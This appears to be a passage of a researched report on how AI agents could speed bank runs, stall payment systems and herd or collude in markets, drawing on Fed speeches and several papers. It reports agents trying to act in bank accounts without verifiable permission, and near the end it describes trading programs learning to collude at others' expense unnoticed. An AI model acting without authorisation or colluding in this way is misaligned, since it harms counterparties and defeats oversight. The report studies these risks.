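A depositor can safely keep her money in the bank if she expects others to withdraw 25, but should withdraw if she expects them to withdraw 40. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank pays out 65 and the holders of the last 35 get nothing, although all 100 would have been safe if depositors had left their money in the bank.

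The result depends heavily on the half-price sale, and the bank could get a better price with more time. If it had a month to find buyers at 90% of full value, its loans would bring in 81. With its cash, it would then have 101, enough to repay every depositor. The speed of the run can therefore determine whether the bank fails, even when its customers are equally frightened. So agents could make banks more fragile by withdrawing money faster, even if they are no more likely to withdraw it than the people they act for.

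### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank runs can already happen very fast without AI. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, had invested much of its deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

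The bank held about $173 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, so it lost roughly a quarter of them on the first day. Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) gives the same share. In 2008 Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, lost $19 billion over 16 days.

The Fed's review attributed the speed to social media, digital banking and an unusual set of customers. Many were start-ups that shared investors, and 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The bank was also badly prepared to borrow. It had pledged few assets to the Fed in advance, had not tested the process, and could not move its securities there in time.

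The bank may have been unsound, however. It had around $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it meant to hold to maturity, close to its entire equity. Depositors therefore had good reason to leave, so the episode is better evidence of how fast a run can happen than of whether fear alone can make a healthy bank fail.

It also limits what one can blame on AI in future. If depositors using group chats and banking apps can withdraw a quarter of a bank's deposits in a day, agents would at most cut that time to minutes. They may have a larger effect on which depositors run. Most households don't watch their bank's bond losses, but an agent could do it for them, and a bank with millions of ordinary customers might then face depositors as alert as Silicon Valley Bank's.

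### Barr's warning

Before he spoke about AI agents, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was already worried about how quickly deposits can move. In his last week as the Fed's head of supervision, he said supervisors needed to see deposit movements in real time, with enough history to tell what is normal (American Banker, *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*). He discussed agents in Milan on 16 November 2026, in what he described as his fourth speech devoted exclusively to AI in a year (Barr 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).

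Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An AI agent could move their money as soon as it notices that another account pays more interest or that the bank shows signs of trouble. If many customers used similar agents, a run could happen within minutes, leaving too little time for the bank to raise cash or for regulators to step in, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

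Withdrawals made to earn more interest can trigger withdrawals made out of fear. In the worked example, suppose a rival bank raises its rate and agents move 20 of deposits there in one morning. Nobody has panicked, but another 10 of withdrawals will use up the first bank's cushion. Agents that watch for signs of trouble can see the outflow without knowing its cause, and some may treat it as a warning and withdraw deposits too.

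Barr offered limited evidence for his bank-run scenario. He said that large banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable permission, but Infobae notes that he neither named the banks nor said how often it happened. Those attempts show that some agents are trying to get into accounts, but not that they would leave a weak bank together. He was speaking for himself rather than for the Fed, and called himself an optimist about AI in the long run. In the Fed's survey for its latest *Financial Stability Report*, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, but the worries that CNA lists from it are cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI profits, not the bank run, which Barr added himself.

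Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons why an assistant such as Meta's Muse won't move everyone's money out of their banks any time soon. The technical hurdles remain as long as banks can refuse access to outside agents. Inertia is a weaker safeguard. People leave money in accounts that pay little interest because moving it is a chore, and they might give that chore to an agent. Once they do, inertia no longer keeps the money in place. It still slows the decision to use an agent, because someone who hasn't changed banks in twenty years may not hurry to let software do it.

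### What slows or stops a run

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Suppose insurance covers 75 of the 100 deposits in the worked example and those customers stay. If every uninsured customer runs, the bank must pay out 25. It pays 20 from cash and sells loans worth 10 to raise the other 5. It still has 80 of loans against 75 of deposits, so it survives and the insurer pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig's main argument for insurance was that depositors who trust it don't run.

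Deposit insurance does less to stop an agent from moving money for a better rate, since the money is equally safe at both banks. Its effect also depends on the owner's instructions. An agent told to keep cash available at all times might leave a troubled bank to avoid a few days' wait for the insurer to pay, even though its owner would lose nothing. On the other hand, agents could easily do what is tedious for people and spread a company's cash over many banks, keeping each deposit below the insurance limit. That would leave less uninsured money to be withdrawn in a run.

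Central bank lending lets a bank pay depositors without selling its loans cheaply. If the central bank in the example lends 80 against the 90 of loans, the bank can repay all 100 and sell nothing. But somebody must first value the loans and confirm that the bank may pledge them, and Silicon Valley Bank ran out of time to do this. A US lawmaker interviewed by Banking Dive wants the Federal Reserve to see every bank's pledgeable assets in real time, so that it could lend at once if a run began at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. He wants small banks included because an online rumour can start a run on any of them. Such a system would help a bank that is short of cash, but if the loans have gone bad, it would only let the first depositors withdraw their money at the central bank's risk.

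The bluntest remedy is to limit access to accounts. Suppose the bank in the example stops paying once it has handed out its 20 of cash. It never has to sell a loan, the remaining 80 of deposits are safe, and patient depositors have no reason to rush. Diamond and Dybvig showed that this works when the bank knows how many people need their money. If 25 need it, the last 5 can't pay their rent or their staff. Cyprus went much further in 2013, when it closed its banks for nearly two weeks and then capped cash withdrawals at €300 a day. Limits can also backfire, because an agent that predicts a freeze has a strong reason to withdraw before it starts.

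Barr's proposals are a milder version of the same idea. Infobae reports that he asked for strict authentication, the customer's explicit consent to each action, technical limits on what an agent may do, and rules that make agents respect norms and values. Requiring consent to each transfer would slow a run because agents would have to wait for customers to approve, but it would not stop one, since Silicon Valley Bank's customers readily withdrew their money themselves. A cap on transfers by agents would be more effective, but the bank must be able to tell agents from customers, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password may look just like the owner.

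### Pay now or wait

A payment system can stall even if every bank has enough money for the whole day. The central bank usually settles large payments one at a time and in full, an arrangement called real-time gross settlement. A big bank may send many times its account balance in a day, because the money it receives in the morning pays for what it sends in the afternoon. A bank that sends first must use its own cash or borrow for a few hours, which it can avoid by waiting for money from other banks.

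Morten Bech and Rod Garratt modeled this choice as a game in *The Intraday Liquidity Management Game* (2003). Two banks each owe the other the same amount, and each can pay early or late. The costs below are illustrative, with Bank A's listed first.

| | Bank B pays early | Bank B pays late |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A pays early** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Bank A pays late** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

If both banks pay early, their payments offset each other and neither needs to borrow. If only one pays early, it pays 3 for credit. Paying late costs a bank 1 because its customers have to wait.

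Suppose Bank A thinks Bank B will pay early with probability *p*. Paying early costs A an average of 3(1 − *p*), and paying late always costs 1. Early payment is cheaper only if

3(1 − *p*) < 1, that is, *p* > 2/3.

A bank that thinks the chances are even will therefore wait, because paying early would cost it 1.5 on average. If both banks wait, each loses 1, and neither can do better by being the only one to pay early. The game has the same structure as the choice between holding and selling a bond, but with a higher threshold.

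Bech and Garratt found that the central bank's credit terms can change which game the banks are playing. The numbers above apply when the central bank charges a fee on what a bank actually borrows. If it instead requires banks to pledge securities, a bank may have to tie them up before it knows whether the other will pay. Suppose this costs 2 for each half of the day, and delay still costs 1. Each bank's cost is then 2 if both pay early and 3 if both pay late. If only one pays early, it ties up securities all day at a cost of 4, while the other needs no securities and bears only the delay cost of 1. Waiting is now cheaper whatever the other bank does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The form of central bank credit can therefore matter more than how sophisticated the banks' software is.

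After the attacks of 11 September 2001, damage to communications prevented some banks in New York, above all the Bank of New York, from sending payments, and other banks no longer knew what payments to expect. James McAndrews and Simon Potter of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that this disrupted the usual coordination, in which banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. The Fed lent about $45 billion directly to banks on 12 September, which helped restore it. Many payment systems can also net stuck payments against each other, which reduces the cash banks need.

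### Programs that manage a bank's payments

Bank of Canada researchers have tested whether software can learn this job. In *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Pablo Castro, Ajit Desai, Garratt and colleagues used programs that learn by trial and error which actions cost least. Each program played a bank, choosing how much cash to set aside in the morning and how quickly to send payments during the day. Setting cash aside, delaying payments and borrowing from the central bank at the end of the day were all costly.

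In a simple two-bank game where the researchers could calculate the best policy, the programs learned it. In more complicated versions, where the best policy could not be calculated, both programs still learned to reduce their costs. This is encouraging for a bank that wants to automate its treasury, but less informative about the system as a whole, because each program learned to minimise its own costs given what the other did. In the early-or-late game, two banks that do this can both end up paying late.

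Learning by trial and error could even favour the late outcome. Suppose two new programs begin by choosing at random. Early payment then costs each of them 1.5 on average and late payment costs 1, so each learns to pay late more often, which makes early payment even more expensive for the other. This is a prediction for one set of costs, and Castro and colleagues did not report that it happened. A bank could avoid it by training its program against partners that usually pay early, or by making the program's reward depend partly on the other's delays.

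*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), by Iñaki Aldasoro and Desai for the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether a ChatGPT reasoning model could manage a bank's cash without special training. The model was given written descriptions of the bank's situation and asked what the bank should do. In one scenario, the bank has $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may arrive. The model advised holding back the small payments. Across the scenarios, it kept a cash buffer, put urgent payments first and balanced speed against the use of cash, much as a careful treasurer would. Aldasoro and Desai concluded that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management, with safeguards.

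The advice to hold back the two small payments is sensible for one bank, but those payments are another bank's income. If ten banks each hold back $2 in case something urgent turns up, $20 is unavailable to fund other payments, and each bank receives less money and has more reason to keep its buffer. The experiment could not show this effect because it tested one agent's advice in prepared scenarios rather than a system of agents whose decisions changed each other's income. An easy extension would be to put the same model in charge of every bank, remove some expected payments, and see whether the buffers grow.

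If all the banks used the same model, herding could stall the payment system. It could also help the system, because copies of the model may predict one another well enough to pay early.

### When two banks cut each other's credit

Cautious AI systems can also come into conflict. Banks grant each other credit lines, which are agreed limits on what one may borrow from the other. Suppose a risk system at Bank A cuts Bank B's credit line after a routine data update. Bank B's system treats the cut as a sign that A is short of cash and cuts A's line. Bank A's system then treats that cut as a sign that B is in trouble, although B's system was only reacting to the first cut.

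The following illustration is a piece of arithmetic and does not describe a real incident. Bank A first cuts its line by *s*. B matches a share *b* of each cut that A makes, and A matches a share *a* of each cut by B. So B cuts *bs*, A cuts another *abs*, and so on. A's cuts add up to

*s* + *abs* + (*ab*)²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *ab*),

as long as *ab* is below one. B's cuts add up to *b* times this amount.

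| Share each bank matches | A's first cut | A's total cut | B's total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.7 billion |
| 80% | 1.0 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 90% | 1.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 4.7 billion |

If both banks match each other's cuts in full, *ab* is one and the cuts continue until no credit is left. Because the two shares multiply, one bank that reacts weakly is enough to end the exchange. If A ignores B's reply, *a* is zero and A's total cut stays at 1 billion, however strongly B's system reacts.

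Automation does not change these totals unless it changes the shares. At 80%, A's first six cuts make up over 90% of its eventual total, and the sixth is the eleventh move in the exchange. If each reply takes a working day, reaching that point takes more than two weeks, and in that time a treasurer will probably phone the other bank to ask what is going on. If each reply takes a minute, the lines will be mostly gone before anybody reads the first alert. A faster exchange therefore does harm by removing the chance to interrupt it. A bank could restore that chance by letting its system match one cut automatically but requiring a person's approval for the second.

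### From profit to survival

A bank's system reacts so strongly because financial firms put survival before profit under stress, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. In their account, firms maximise profit on condition that they don't go bankrupt, and on most days bankruptcy is too remote for the condition to matter. Under stress, firms hoard liquidity, sell risky assets and hold the safest assets they can find, such as money at the central bank. This causes runs, fire sales and a shortage of credit.

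People behave this way too, so this argument alone doesn't show anything specific to AI. Danielsson and Uthemann address this with a model in which many participants, some human and some AI, must each choose whether to run or stay. The system's resilience, θ, is the share of participants that can run without causing it to fail. Running earns nothing, while staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if the system survives.

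Each participant has only a blurry estimate of θ and must guess how many others will run. A participant at the dividing line between the two choices regards every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The system then survives with probability θ, so staying earns *b*θ − *c* on average. This is zero at

θ* = *c*/*b*.

A crisis occurs below this threshold but not above it. With *c* = 4 and *b* = 10, the threshold is 0.4, so a system that could survive losing 35% of its participants still collapses, because too many of them expect more than 35% to run.

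In the model, AI's first effect is to give participants better information. Suppose their estimates can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, and AI cuts the largest error to 0.02. The model's solutions for these two cases differ clearly.

| Resilience of the system | Who runs, with blurry estimates | Who runs, with sharp estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | about 28%, no crisis | nobody |
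| 0.35 | about 53%, crisis | everybody |

Better information makes the switch more abrupt but doesn't make a crisis more likely, because the threshold is 0.4 in both columns. Participants no longer run unnecessarily when the system is slightly stronger than the threshold, but they all run when it is slightly weaker. Supervisors would also get less warning, because with sharp estimates they would never see a quarter of the participants leave, which is a visible sign of strain.

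Speed works differently. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that an AI agent which tries to run always gets out, while a human succeeds only with probability *p*. Blocked withdrawals drain nothing, so the threshold is *c*/*b* multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. If AI agents make up a share μ of the participants,

θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

When *p* is one half, the threshold is 0.2 if everyone is human, 0.3 if half are AI agents and 0.4 if all are. A system with a resilience of 0.25 is therefore safe when everyone is human but collapses in the other two cases. By the same formula, a limit that blocks half of the agents' withdrawals would bring the threshold back to 0.2 even if every participant were an AI agent, so in the model, limits on access prevent some runs altogether.

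On these assumptions, AI makes the switch sharper and makes it happen to stronger systems too. The model does not show that AI makes the switch faster, because it does not represent time. Everyone decides once, and "speed" only means a better chance of getting out. Danielsson and Uthemann argue separately that AI could compress days or weeks into minutes or hours. This is plausible given Silicon Valley Bank and the flash crash, but it does not follow from their equations, and they do not test the model on data.

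The switch is sharper only if AI has better information in a crisis, which the same paper gives reasons to doubt. Every crisis differs in its details from those in the training data, and the authorities often don't know in advance how they will respond, so no dataset can contain their reaction. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI is least reliable when decisions matter most, and they concede that its advantage in spotting crises may not extend to unprecedented ones. If so, estimates would become less precise under stress and the switch would be more gradual.

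AI agents could still drain a sound bank if they all made the same mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann also consider what happens when participants rely more on shared information than on their own. Once the shared signal is precise enough relative to private information, no single threshold separates banks that survive from banks that fail, and the same bank may do either depending on how everyone interprets the signal. Agents with similar data and designs are more exposed to this than people are, and a small amount of coordinated false news could be enough to start a run. This route seems more worrying because it doesn't require the agents to be right.

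A firm's instructions to its agent can matter as much as the agent's abilities. An agent told never to let cash fall below 20 will lend freely at 21 and stop at 19. If several banks use the same floor, one bank's refusal to lend can push the next below it. An instruction to lend a little less at 25, and less again at 22, would make the reduction in lending more gradual. Risk managers could therefore control how abruptly the bank cuts lending without changing the model. Experiments that simulate bank runs with AI agents can test whether agents follow such gradual instructions under pressure.

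Danielsson and Uthemann agree with the optimists that AI could calm markets after small shocks, and they predict quieter ordinary days but worse extreme ones. For the extremes, they propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once stress reaches a set level. If agents know that the central bank will step in after prices fall by a certain amount, they have less reason to choose a strategy that pays only after a larger fall.

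The proposal would work like deposit insurance for a faster system, and it has the same weakness, because banks that can count on the money have less reason to keep cash of their own. An automatic lender would also have to distinguish, within minutes, a bank that is short of cash from one that is bankrupt. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses show how hard that can be, even with access to the bank's accounts.

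## Do AI agents run, herd or collude in experiments?

AI agents have run, herded and colluded in experiments, but small changes in the set-up can make each behaviour appear or disappear. The results also depend heavily on the kind of AI. Programs that learn by trial and error tend to converge on the same behaviour, which sometimes leaves them worse off. Large language models given identical instructions can disagree about what the others will do, but they can also all sell in response to the same bad news.

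### A fund that investors can leave

*Ex Machina*, a working paper for the European Central Bank by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared the two kinds of AI in the same game, a standard economic model of a mutual fund with AI agents in place of the investors. A mutual fund lets investors redeem their shares for cash at short notice, even if its assets take time to sell, so it can suffer a run much as a bank can.

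The fund in the game has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem now or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. But the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that 1, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* other investors redeem, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The fraction is the share of the original assets left for each remaining investor. With θ at 0.6, the payoffs are as follows.

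| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor should therefore stay if she expects fewer than 20 others to redeem. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better, because the fund pays less than 1 even if nobody redeems early. When θ is above 0.77, staying is better even if all 29 others redeem. Between those values, the investors face the same problem as depositors in a sound bank, and either everyone staying or everyone redeeming can be a stable outcome.

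Anand and colleagues ran the game at 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1. They first ran it with only one active investor, and both kinds of AI correctly switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.5. This showed that both could judge the investment, so any problems with 30 investors had to come from the presence of the others.

### Why trial and error ends in a run

The first kind of investor used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation. Each program kept two estimates for every level of θ, one for redeeming and one for staying. After each round it updated the estimate for the action it had just taken:

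new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

At first the programs chose at random. As training went on, they experimented less and picked the action with the higher estimate more often. Anand and colleagues trained the group of 30 from scratch 25 times, for 500,000 rounds each time.

When the fund's return was certain, the programs all redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. An investor who expects the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay would use the same threshold, which makes sense because the others do act at random early in training. The programs redeemed needlessly only when θ was between 0.50 and 0.56.

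The researchers then made default possible, so that the fund paid out with probability θ and otherwise lost everything. At θ = 0.8, an investor in a fund that nobody leaves has an 80% chance of getting 2 and otherwise gets nothing. The average is 1.6, the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average payout should not change her behaviour. But the programs now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85. Anand and colleagues concluded that, with enough training, staying would be truly stable only at θ = 1, where the fund cannot default.

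They attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6. A default pays nothing and lowers the estimate by a tenth, so one default takes it to 1.44 and five in a row take it to 0.94, below the 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is 1 in 3,125, but it will almost certainly happen in such a long training period. The program then starts to redeem, and while it redeems it learns nothing more about staying. Only a random experiment could correct the mistake, and those are rare late in training. Its redemptions also make staying less rewarding for the other programs.

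In the run at θ = 0.8, each program makes a mistake that its owner could correct alone by training it better. The run looks like a coordination failure because it leaves every investor with 1 instead of 1.6, but staying would earn about 1.05 on average even if all 29 others redeemed. For θ between 0.56 and 0.77, the problem is harder because a program that stays loses once everyone else redeems.

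The size of the effect depends on how severe the bad outcomes are. When a default still paid back 0.75 and the researchers kept the average return the same, the programs switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower. When all 50 investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, the switching point rose from about 0.85 to 0.95. Giving less weight to the latest payoff only delayed the run. At θ = 0.8, the programs first learned to stay and then drifted back to redeeming, although the slowest learners were still staying when training ended.

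Anand and colleagues accept that programs would judge staying more accurately if they kept experimenting, but consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money. This is the most doubtful step in their argument, because a firm can let a program experiment cheaply in a simulation, then turn off its learning before it handles real money. The result is most relevant to firms whose programs keep learning from live gains and losses, and no public data show how many firms use such programs.

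### Why identical language models disagree

For the second kind of investor, Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sent the model the same description of the game 30 times, once for each investor, with its randomness setting at zero. They did this three times in each condition.

The possibility of default made almost no difference, because the model calculated the average payoff instead of learning from bad rounds. The agents all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high, but in the middle range some redeemed and some stayed.

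To find out why, the researchers had another language model sort the agents' written reasoning by what each agent believed about the others. At θ = 0.55, the agents that expected everyone to settle on the best outcome for the group stayed. Agents redeemed if they expected everyone to play safe, assumed the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or looked only at the worst case.

The agents agreed on how many redemptions by others would wipe out the advantage of staying, but disagreed on how many to expect. In the version with default, the threshold at θ = 0.55 is 13.3 redemptions, and the agents' estimates averaged 13.6.

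Copies of one model disagreed even with the randomness turned off. Anand and colleagues explain that separate requests still produce tiny numerical differences in the computation. These differences normally don't matter, but here the model was close to the boundary between several defensible arguments, so a tiny difference was enough to change which one it produced.

A partial run does less damage than a full one. An investor who stays earns 1.07 even if 15 others leave at θ = 0.6. But the fund's manager will find it hard to decide how much cash to hold when 5 investors might leave, or 25.

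The agents became more predictable when each saw only its own estimate of θ, which could be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. They all reasoned the same way, redeeming if their estimate was below a cut-off and expecting the others to do likewise. This is the threshold logic of Danielsson and Uthemann's model of bank runs. At a true θ of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. The Q-learning programs reacted differently to such noise, redeeming more than theory predicts but settling on a partial run rather than a complete one.

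The language model may have performed well partly because the problem was so neat. Some agents recognised the game as a known type from economics, and the prompt told them exactly how large the errors could be. A real investor's agent would get a news feed instead of a formula. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as fewer agents took the action equivalent to redeeming when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors and called the choices A and B. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models cautious about money, but did not test this.

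The experiment also used only one language model, which made a single decision with no memory of earlier rounds. Nobody put Q-learning programs and language models into the same fund, where the models would have to estimate how many of the programs had already suffered losses.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

The best evidence against the fear of herding comes from a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with language models.

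Eight traders deal one at a time in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price moves after each trade, and everyone can see the earlier trades. In one version, the price fully reflects what those trades reveal, so each trader should follow her own signal. In the other, the price reacts too slowly. After several purchases, it can make sense to buy even with a signal that the asset is worth 0, because the earlier buyers probably had signals that it is worth 100.

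Hansen and Lee used four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each version of the experiment, each model played all eight traders in four sessions of eight trading rounds. The table shows how often traders bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one.

| Version | Finance professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying others never pays | 46% | 61% |
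| Copying others can pay | 51% | 97% |

The professionals made the same trade regardless of their signal in around 20% of decisions. The AI agents did so in about 9% of decisions in the first version, where they traded against the crowd, and never in the second.

The agents acted independently partly because they didn't pay attention to earlier trades. In one session, an agent considered what to do with a bad signal when the price had fallen to 15.52. It calculated a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, valued it at 30 and decided to buy. But four of the six earlier traders had sold, which was strong evidence that the asset was worthless. In the second version, copying would have been profitable in more than a third of the decisions, but the agents never copied in those cases.

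A firm that wants its agents to make money would probably correct them if they missed profitable chances to copy others. Hansen and Lee imitated this correction by telling the agents when copying was profitable. In the second version of the experiment, the agents given this information herded in 47% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 82%. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. They also made some trades that ignored their signal for no good reason. The agents that herded least had not been tuned for profit, and a bank is unlikely to deploy such agents.

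Hansen and Lee also define herding narrowly, as a trader ignoring her own information to copy others, and they explicitly leave aside the worry that many firms will use similar models. Their agents received separate signals, which often differed. If all eight had received the same signal, they would nearly always have traded together, because they followed their signals 97% of the time.

The colours of the signals also misled some agents. The original signals were white and blue. Using green for good news and red for bad news changed little, but when Hansen and Lee reversed these two colours, agents traded exactly the wrong way in a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, although the instructions stated what each colour meant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected. This suggests that newer models may not have this weakness, but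 a test with red and green cannot show which other associations they have picked up from their training data.

### When every agent reads the same news

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the case that Hansen and Lee left out. They gave three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a position in one stock and showed them a false headline. All three models sold the whole position. The models did the same in response to real hoaxes, including a fake press release from 2000 that cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

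Wang and Saxena then fed the measured decisions into a simulated market with hundreds of agents. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. A second test simulated a fall the size of the 2010 flash crash, without false news. Adding 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. This is some evidence on whether AI agents would buy or sell in a crisis, which the leverage example depended on. But it shows what happens if they sell, and a model that responds differently to falling prices could give the opposite result.

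The crash after the false headline also depends on each agent selling everything in one order, and on all the orders arriving within one decision cycle. A large fund would normally split such a sale to avoid moving the price. Selling everything in one order is more plausible for thousands of small investors whose agents each hold a few shares.

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, 7 of which had published code. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None of the published code enforced a limit on losses or position size outside the model. Adding such controls to the simulation removed both the crash and the amplification. These designs are research prototypes, and none of the published code could place an order, so the review is weak evidence of what banks use. It is more relevant to small firms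 and private investors who build on free code. The detailed ratings also deserve some caution, because a language model assessing the designs in parallel disagreed with the human experts on 53% of them.

Using different models may provide less variety than it seems to. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

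*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With *n* = 10 and a result of 1.4, ρ is about 0.7. They also cite an experiment in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike.

Advice about real shares shows a similar pattern. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models favoured large companies and shares that had recently risen, and chose mainly by how much media attention a company received. Households that follow such advice would own many of the same shares and react to the same headlines. However, the study covered only recommendations, which did not move any market.

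In contests with real money, however, language models traded differently from one another. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models each received $10,000 per contest to trade US technology shares for two weeks. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, Grok made 158 trades in one contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, whereas Gemini readily bet on falls. Only 6 of the 32 results showed a profit. A few short contests are weak evidence, but they make it hard to claim that all language models trade alike.

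Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict. An alarming headline about a company gives every model the same strong reason to sell, whereas an instruction to make money in technology shares, or a question about what 29 other investors will do, allows many reasonable responses. If so, language models would add variety to trading on ordinary days, but much less when dramatic news arrives.

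The effect on prices is less clear when language models trade with each other for longer. Hansen and Lee cite experiments in which AI traders kept prices close to an asset's underlying value, which would mean fewer bubbles. But *Machine Spirits* (2026), which also reports experiments with AI traders, concludes that markets of such agents can behave in many ways and that it is hard to know in advance whether a bubble will form.

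### Depositors who read each other's posts

Hansen and Lee's agents mostly overlooked a bare list of trades. They might pay more attention to written messages, which are more like the text that language models learn from. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated bank depositors who can read what others write.

In each round, a language model receives a depositor's situation, decides whether to withdraw, and can write a post for other depositors to read. The depositors differ in their risk tolerance and in how much they trust the bank's figures or each other. Rajan and Ruaño based the network between depositors on Twitter activity in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The simulated bank pays withdrawals from cash, then sells assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of withdrawals per round.

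The study included 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points, as well as separate simulations with the full language model. Withdrawals spread more often and faster when depositors had more connections, even if the bank's finances stayed the same. Runs could also spread between banks that shared depositors. The risk of a second failure rose abruptly once the spillover rate, which sets how strongly distress at one bank affects depositors at another, reached about 0.10.

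A sudden jump like this is typical of chain reactions. It resembles the change in Nagaraj and Lee's cascade model when each event triggers one more on average. The exact value of 0.10 has no direct equivalent in a real banking system, so a supervisor could not measure it and raise an alarm at 0.09.

Rajan and Ruaño also reproduced the order in which banks got into trouble in 2023, but they had used data from that crisis to set up the scenario, so the match is weaker support than it seems. They present the model as a proof of concept, not a forecast.

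More importantly, the language model in this study stands in for people. Rajan and Ruaño chose an off-the-shelf model because it behaved roughly like the human subjects of an earlier laboratory experiment on bank runs, and they found that attempts to tune it made it less realistic. A deposit agent of the kind Barr worries about would have different instructions and information, and might ignore social media. The study shows that a language model can take part in a run that spreads through messages, but not how an agent told to protect its owner's savings would behave.

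### Coordination at others' expense

A small example shows why collusion pays. Suppose two traders privately know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 |
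| Hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |

Both traders earn more by holding back than by competing, but the people who sell to them get a worse price, and the market price stays further from the true value. Each trader can earn more in a single round by cheating. A trader who buys 3,750 shares while the other keeps to 2,500 makes about $14,060, some $1,560 more than by holding back. But the price then ends at $106.25 instead of $105, which reveals the cheating. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, the cheat earns about $1,390 less in every later round than by holding back, so the extra profit is gone after two such rounds.

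In simulations at the Wharton School, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs can learn to hold back in this way. They gave reinforcement-learning programs private information about an asset and let them trade repeatedly. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, the programs coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have under competition.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two ways that trading programs come to collude. In one, the programs learn to punish a rival when the price shows that someone has traded too much. This works best when few other people are trading, because their orders also move the price and can hide the excess trading. In the other, a program that trades aggressively and has bad luck may stop trying that strategy. If its rivals have also stopped, they all hold back and profit without any threat of punishment.

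That second route resembles the hot stove effect, as Anand and colleagues point out. Programs that learn too much from their losses end up in a run that hurts all of them when they invest in a fund, but they profit at others' expense when they trade in a market with private information. An exchange would miss this flaw in both cases if it checked only whether programs communicate or whether anyone designed them to collude.

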